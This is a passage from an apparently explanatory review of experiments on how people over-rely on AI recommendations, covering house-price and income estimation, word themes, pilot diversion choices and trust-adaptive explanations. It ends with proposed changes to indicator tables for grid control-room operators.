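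An earlier paper, *Intelligent Decision Assistance Versus Automated Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Kühl and Satzger, 2021), similarly suggested that software should withhold its answer and show only its explanations. It cites research in which explicit recommendations worked better for simple tasks and plain information for complex ones.

Experiments on the idea have had conflicting results. Le and colleagues asked 302 online participants whether houses were low, medium or high in price. The model was wrong on six of the 12 houses. Its evidence consisted of weights for features such as age and location.

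| Shown to participants | Agreed with the model when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Its answer and the evidence for it | 82% | 74% |
| The same evidence, with the answer hidden | 59% | 54% |
| Evidence on all three price ranges, no answer | 76% | 53% |

Showing people evidence on every option widened the gap between right and wrong from 8 points to 22 without slowing them down. Showing only the evidence for the answer and hiding the answer itself helped much less, partly because people couldn't tell what the evidence was meant to support.

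However, agreement with an answer that people never saw is not quite reliance, because some of them would have made the model's mistakes on their own. No group worked without the model, so it's unclear how many. Showing evidence instead of a verdict also doesn't help when both contain the same error. For one expensive house, the evidence pointed entirely to a medium price, and everyone who saw it in a follow-up with written comments chose medium.

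Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, found no benefit. 375 online participants estimated how likely each of four people was to earn more than the median income. One group could click to see evidence for and against, again in the form of feature weights. The average squared gap between their estimates and the truth was 0.230, compared with 0.173 for people who saw only a recommendation and 0.200 for people without AI. (Always answering 50% would give 0.25.) The differences were not significant, but they don't suggest that evidence on request helped. People who could request evidence also took about ten seconds longer per case than people who saw only a recommendation, and only 63% of them opened the evidence in every round.

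The studies probably disagree partly because their models differed in accuracy. Le and colleagues chose houses so that the model failed on half of them, so getting people to rely on it less did little harm to their decisions. Kornowicz's model was right on about 15 of 20 cases, so ignoring it did more harm. Real control-room software is probably closer to Kornowicz's model in accuracy, because nobody would install software that was wrong half the time.

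Neither experiment used predicted outcomes. In a table of predicted outcomes for a power grid, low loading would be evidence for a plan and extra switching would be evidence against it. Operators should find this easier to interpret than feature weights. GridOptions already shows options in roughly this way, but its developers have not tested whether that reduces over-reliance.

### The same accuracy with a different threshold

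An interface can change people's decisions without changing how many they get right. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, showed sets of 16 words to 290 online participants in the UK and asked whether a particular theme was present. Some sets contained words that only seemed to fit the theme. The AI was right 70% of the time.

Of the five groups, one had no AI and one saw only the AI's recommendation. Two others saw the recommendation, one with an explanation and the other with a tool for exploring other interpretations. The last group could explore the evidence but got no recommendation. Neither accuracy nor sensitivity (here, the ability to tell whether a theme was present) differed significantly between the groups.

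The response criterion did differ. Here it measures how much evidence people wanted before saying a theme was present, not how readily they accepted advice. Compared with people working alone, the criterion was 0.19 lower with a recommendation, 0.34 lower with an explained recommendation and 0.21 lower with a recommendation and the exploring tool. With evidence alone it was 0.09 lower, which was not significant. People who saw recommendations, with or without explanations, lowered their criterion further between the practice rounds and the test, while people with evidence alone did not.

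Benk and Miller call this a hidden bias. In a control room, an operator who normally wants five points of margin before calling a plan safe might accept three if the software has recommended it. The operator could make the same number of mistakes overall, but would accept more unsafe plans and refuse fewer good ones.

Whether such a shift is bad depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. People working alone in this experiment were very reluctant to say that a theme was present, so recommendations may have corrected some excessive caution. The evidence for evidence-only displays is also weaker than it looks, because shifts of 0.09 and 0.19 are not very far apart. The paper's conclusion that expertise gives no protection is based on how much ordinary participants knew about the task, not on how professionals behave.

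People took longer to decide with evidence alone (48.5 seconds per decision) than with a bare recommendation (28.9 seconds). An operator comparing plans for the next day can easily spare the extra 20 seconds, but one dealing with several overloads at once may not be able to.

### Support before the emergency

During normal flight, pilots keep track of nearby airports and the weather so that they have somewhere to go if an engine fails or a passenger falls ill. Software usually doesn't take this preparation into account and gives an answer once the emergency has begun.

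Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, tested an alternative with 32 professional pilots in a flight simulator. Among the tests with professionals, it comes closest to a direct test of indicator-based recommendations. The screen showed a table of airports with columns for flying time, remaining fuel, runway and weather. Eight pilots used each of four versions:

- a plain table, available once an emergency began
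- the same table with *recommendations*, in which a weighted score ranked the airports and marked up to three of them
- *continuous support*, in which the table was open throughout the flight and coloured cells pointed out possible problems, with no ranking by score
- continuous support during normal flight, followed by recommendations in the emergency

Each pilot dealt with an engine failure, a passenger's heart attack and the sudden closure of Hamburg airport. In the first two cases, nearly all the pilots chose the same airport whichever version they used, so little can be learned from these cases about over-reliance. All but one of the 32 pilots took the heart patient to Casablanca, as the software advised, though the researchers had expected them to dislike that advice.

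The closure of Hamburg was the real test. The software recommended Hanover, which looked good in every column. But every other flight bound for Hamburg needed somewhere to land too, and Hanover was filling up. The table had no column for traffic. The researchers counted a pilot as over-reliant if they chose Hanover without considering traffic:

| Version | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | Rejected Hanover because of traffic |
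|---|---|---|
| Plain table | 1 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Both | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

Recommendations led to significantly more over-reliance than the plain table. The other two versions fell in between, but with eight pilots each, they could be as good as the plain table or nearly as bad as the recommendations. The plain table does slightly less well in the right-hand column, because two of the pilots who used it avoided Hanover for other reasons, such as Berlin being closer. By that count, the combined version did just as well.

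Continuous support gave no recommendation, but half of the pilots who used it mistakenly chose Hanover. The colours may explain this, because the software marked slightly wet runways in red, including the one at Berlin. Pilots knew that the runway was fine, but many found the red hard to ignore. One said that "red is always intuitively, it doesn't look so good". Marking a minor problem in a warning colour can influence people's choices much as a ranking does.

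The designs also affected how quickly pilots decided. After the engine failure, pilots with any of the three AI versions decided 85 to 119 seconds sooner than pilots with the plain table, though the gain from recommendations alone just missed significance. Pilots with recommendations alone were no faster than those with continuous support in any scenario, probably because they had to check a suggestion they had not expected. When the passenger fell ill, pilots with both kinds of support decided 82 seconds sooner than those with recommendations alone (p = 0.073). Many of the pilots with both had already chosen Casablanca in case something urgent happened, and the recommendation confirmed their choice.

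That makes continuous support the most promising of these designs for decisions under time pressure, because operators can think through their options beforehand. A grid operator could keep the table open during a quiet shift and know which remedy to try first if a line became overloaded. But preparation goes out of date. Pilots took several minutes to handle the failed engine, and by then the aircraft had moved and they had to reorient themselves. Most pilots had prepared for a different kind of problem than the Hamburg closure. An operator busy with other tasks may also never open the table, whereas pilots have time to look at it during cruise.

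In interviews, 30 of the 32 pilots said that the most useful thing about the software was having all the information in one place. Seventeen found recommendations helpful or wanted them, while 11 rejected them or found them unhelpful. The pilots wanted to know exactly what a number covered, for example whether the remaining fuel included the final reserve, and rarely asked how the AI worked. Operators could similarly ask whether "peak loading 88%" allows for the failure of a second line.

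### Adapting to the user's trust

Cognitive forcing slows everyone down, including people who are already sceptical. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tried to intervene only when people trusted the AI too much or too little. Groups of 30 online participants answered science questions, and groups of 20 doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms. All participants first decided alone, then saw the AI's answer and confidence and decided again. After learning the right answer, they rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

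The ratings predicted what people did next. Doctors who had just reported high trust accepted 26% of wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% at lower levels of trust. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of right diagnoses, up from 40% otherwise. (These figures cover only cases in which the doctor and the AI disagreed at first.)

When trust was above 8, the software therefore added a *counter-explanation*, one or two reasons why its answer might be wrong. When trust was below 5, it added reasons why the answer was right. In a test with 60 participants and a real language model, these adjustments reduced over-reliance at moments of high trust from 56.4% to 42.4%, and under-reliance at moments of low trust from 65.1% to 44.4%. Showing counter-explanations all the time helped less in the earlier experiments, perhaps because people stopped reading them closely.

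On the science questions, people with high trust also made better decisions when they had to wait ten seconds after seeing the advice. Showing people with low trust the message "The AI is thinking..." for ten seconds did not help. Operators in most control rooms can wait ten seconds, even close to a deadline.

The software needs an estimate of how much the operator trusts it, which is hard to get. Participants rated their trust after each of 30 decisions, and they always found out whether the AI had been right. Operators would soon tire of giving these ratings, and one who refuses a plan seldom learns whether it would have worked. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from the interaction instead, but their best estimate correlated only moderately (0.51) with the trust people reported. High trust may also be justified if the tool is good.

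A control room could use a cruder signal, such as an operator accepting ten plans in a row without opening the table of individual lines. The software could then put the plan's weakest indicator at the top of the screen. Nobody has tested this. The software would also have to be open about what it is doing, since showing or hiding evidence according to how much the user seems to trust it could just as easily be a way to manipulate people. Srinivasan and Thomason warn against that use and recommend telling users that the system is modelling their trust.

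### Changing the indicator table

These designs suggest four changes to a table of indicators: hiding the ranking, making alternatives as easy to see as the recommended option, letting the operator set the weights, and flagging what the table leaves out. None of the experiments tests any of these changes separately, and nobody appears to have tested them on control-room operators who were given wrong advice.

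*Hiding the ranking* has the best indirect support. Pilots with the plain table over-relied least, but their version also lacked the colours, so the ranking may not be the only cause of over-reliance. A list without scores also still has a top row. When the passenger had a heart attack, many pilots considered only the first airport in the table, whether the software had sorted it by score or by flying time. An operator in a hurry would probably do the same. The software could ask the operator to pick the column to sort by, or reveal its ranking only after the operator has marked a favourite. Several pilots suggested the second option. Close to a deadline, the delay from hiding the ranking could outweigh the benefit.

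*Showing alternatives as readily as the recommendation* would remove the clicks and waiting that slowed checking in the flight-routing experiment. The software could show the strongest alternative beside the recommended plan, in equal detail. This takes hardly any extra time, so it is a good candidate for urgent decisions. The software must still choose which alternative to show, and a near-copy of the recommended plan would only make the recommendation look better.

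*Letting the operator set the weights* helps when the software has the wrong priorities. Pilots who were given recommendations could edit the criteria, and five of those interviewed said they valued this. But some edited them until their favourite airport came out on top, then took the result as confirmation. One pilot could not get the favourite to the top and reconsidered, which is how the feature should work. To discourage adjusting the weights to fit a favourite, operators could agree on them before a shift, when they don't yet know which plan the weights will favour. The software could also show the weight at which the recommendation changes, such as the 2.3 points of loading per switching action at which A overtakes B in the earlier example. The operator would then need only a rough sense of priorities rather than an exact weight.

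*Flagging what the table omits* addresses the errors that the other three changes can't address. A general warning is unlikely to be enough, because the researchers told every pilot that the AI considered nothing outside the table, and six of the eight with recommendations still overlooked the traffic. A specific note next to Hanover, such as "traffic not checked", might have worked better because it names something the pilot can check with one radio call. A grid table could carry notes such as "maintenance crews not checked" or "forecast last compared with live readings at 09:00".

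Operators would soon stop noticing a permanent list of ten such notes, so the designer would have to show only those that matter in the situation, such as the traffic note when a large airport closes. This helps only with omissions that somebody has thought of. For the rest, one pilot asked for an empty column to fill in by hand, so that a concern the software doesn't account for would at least appear beside the numbers.
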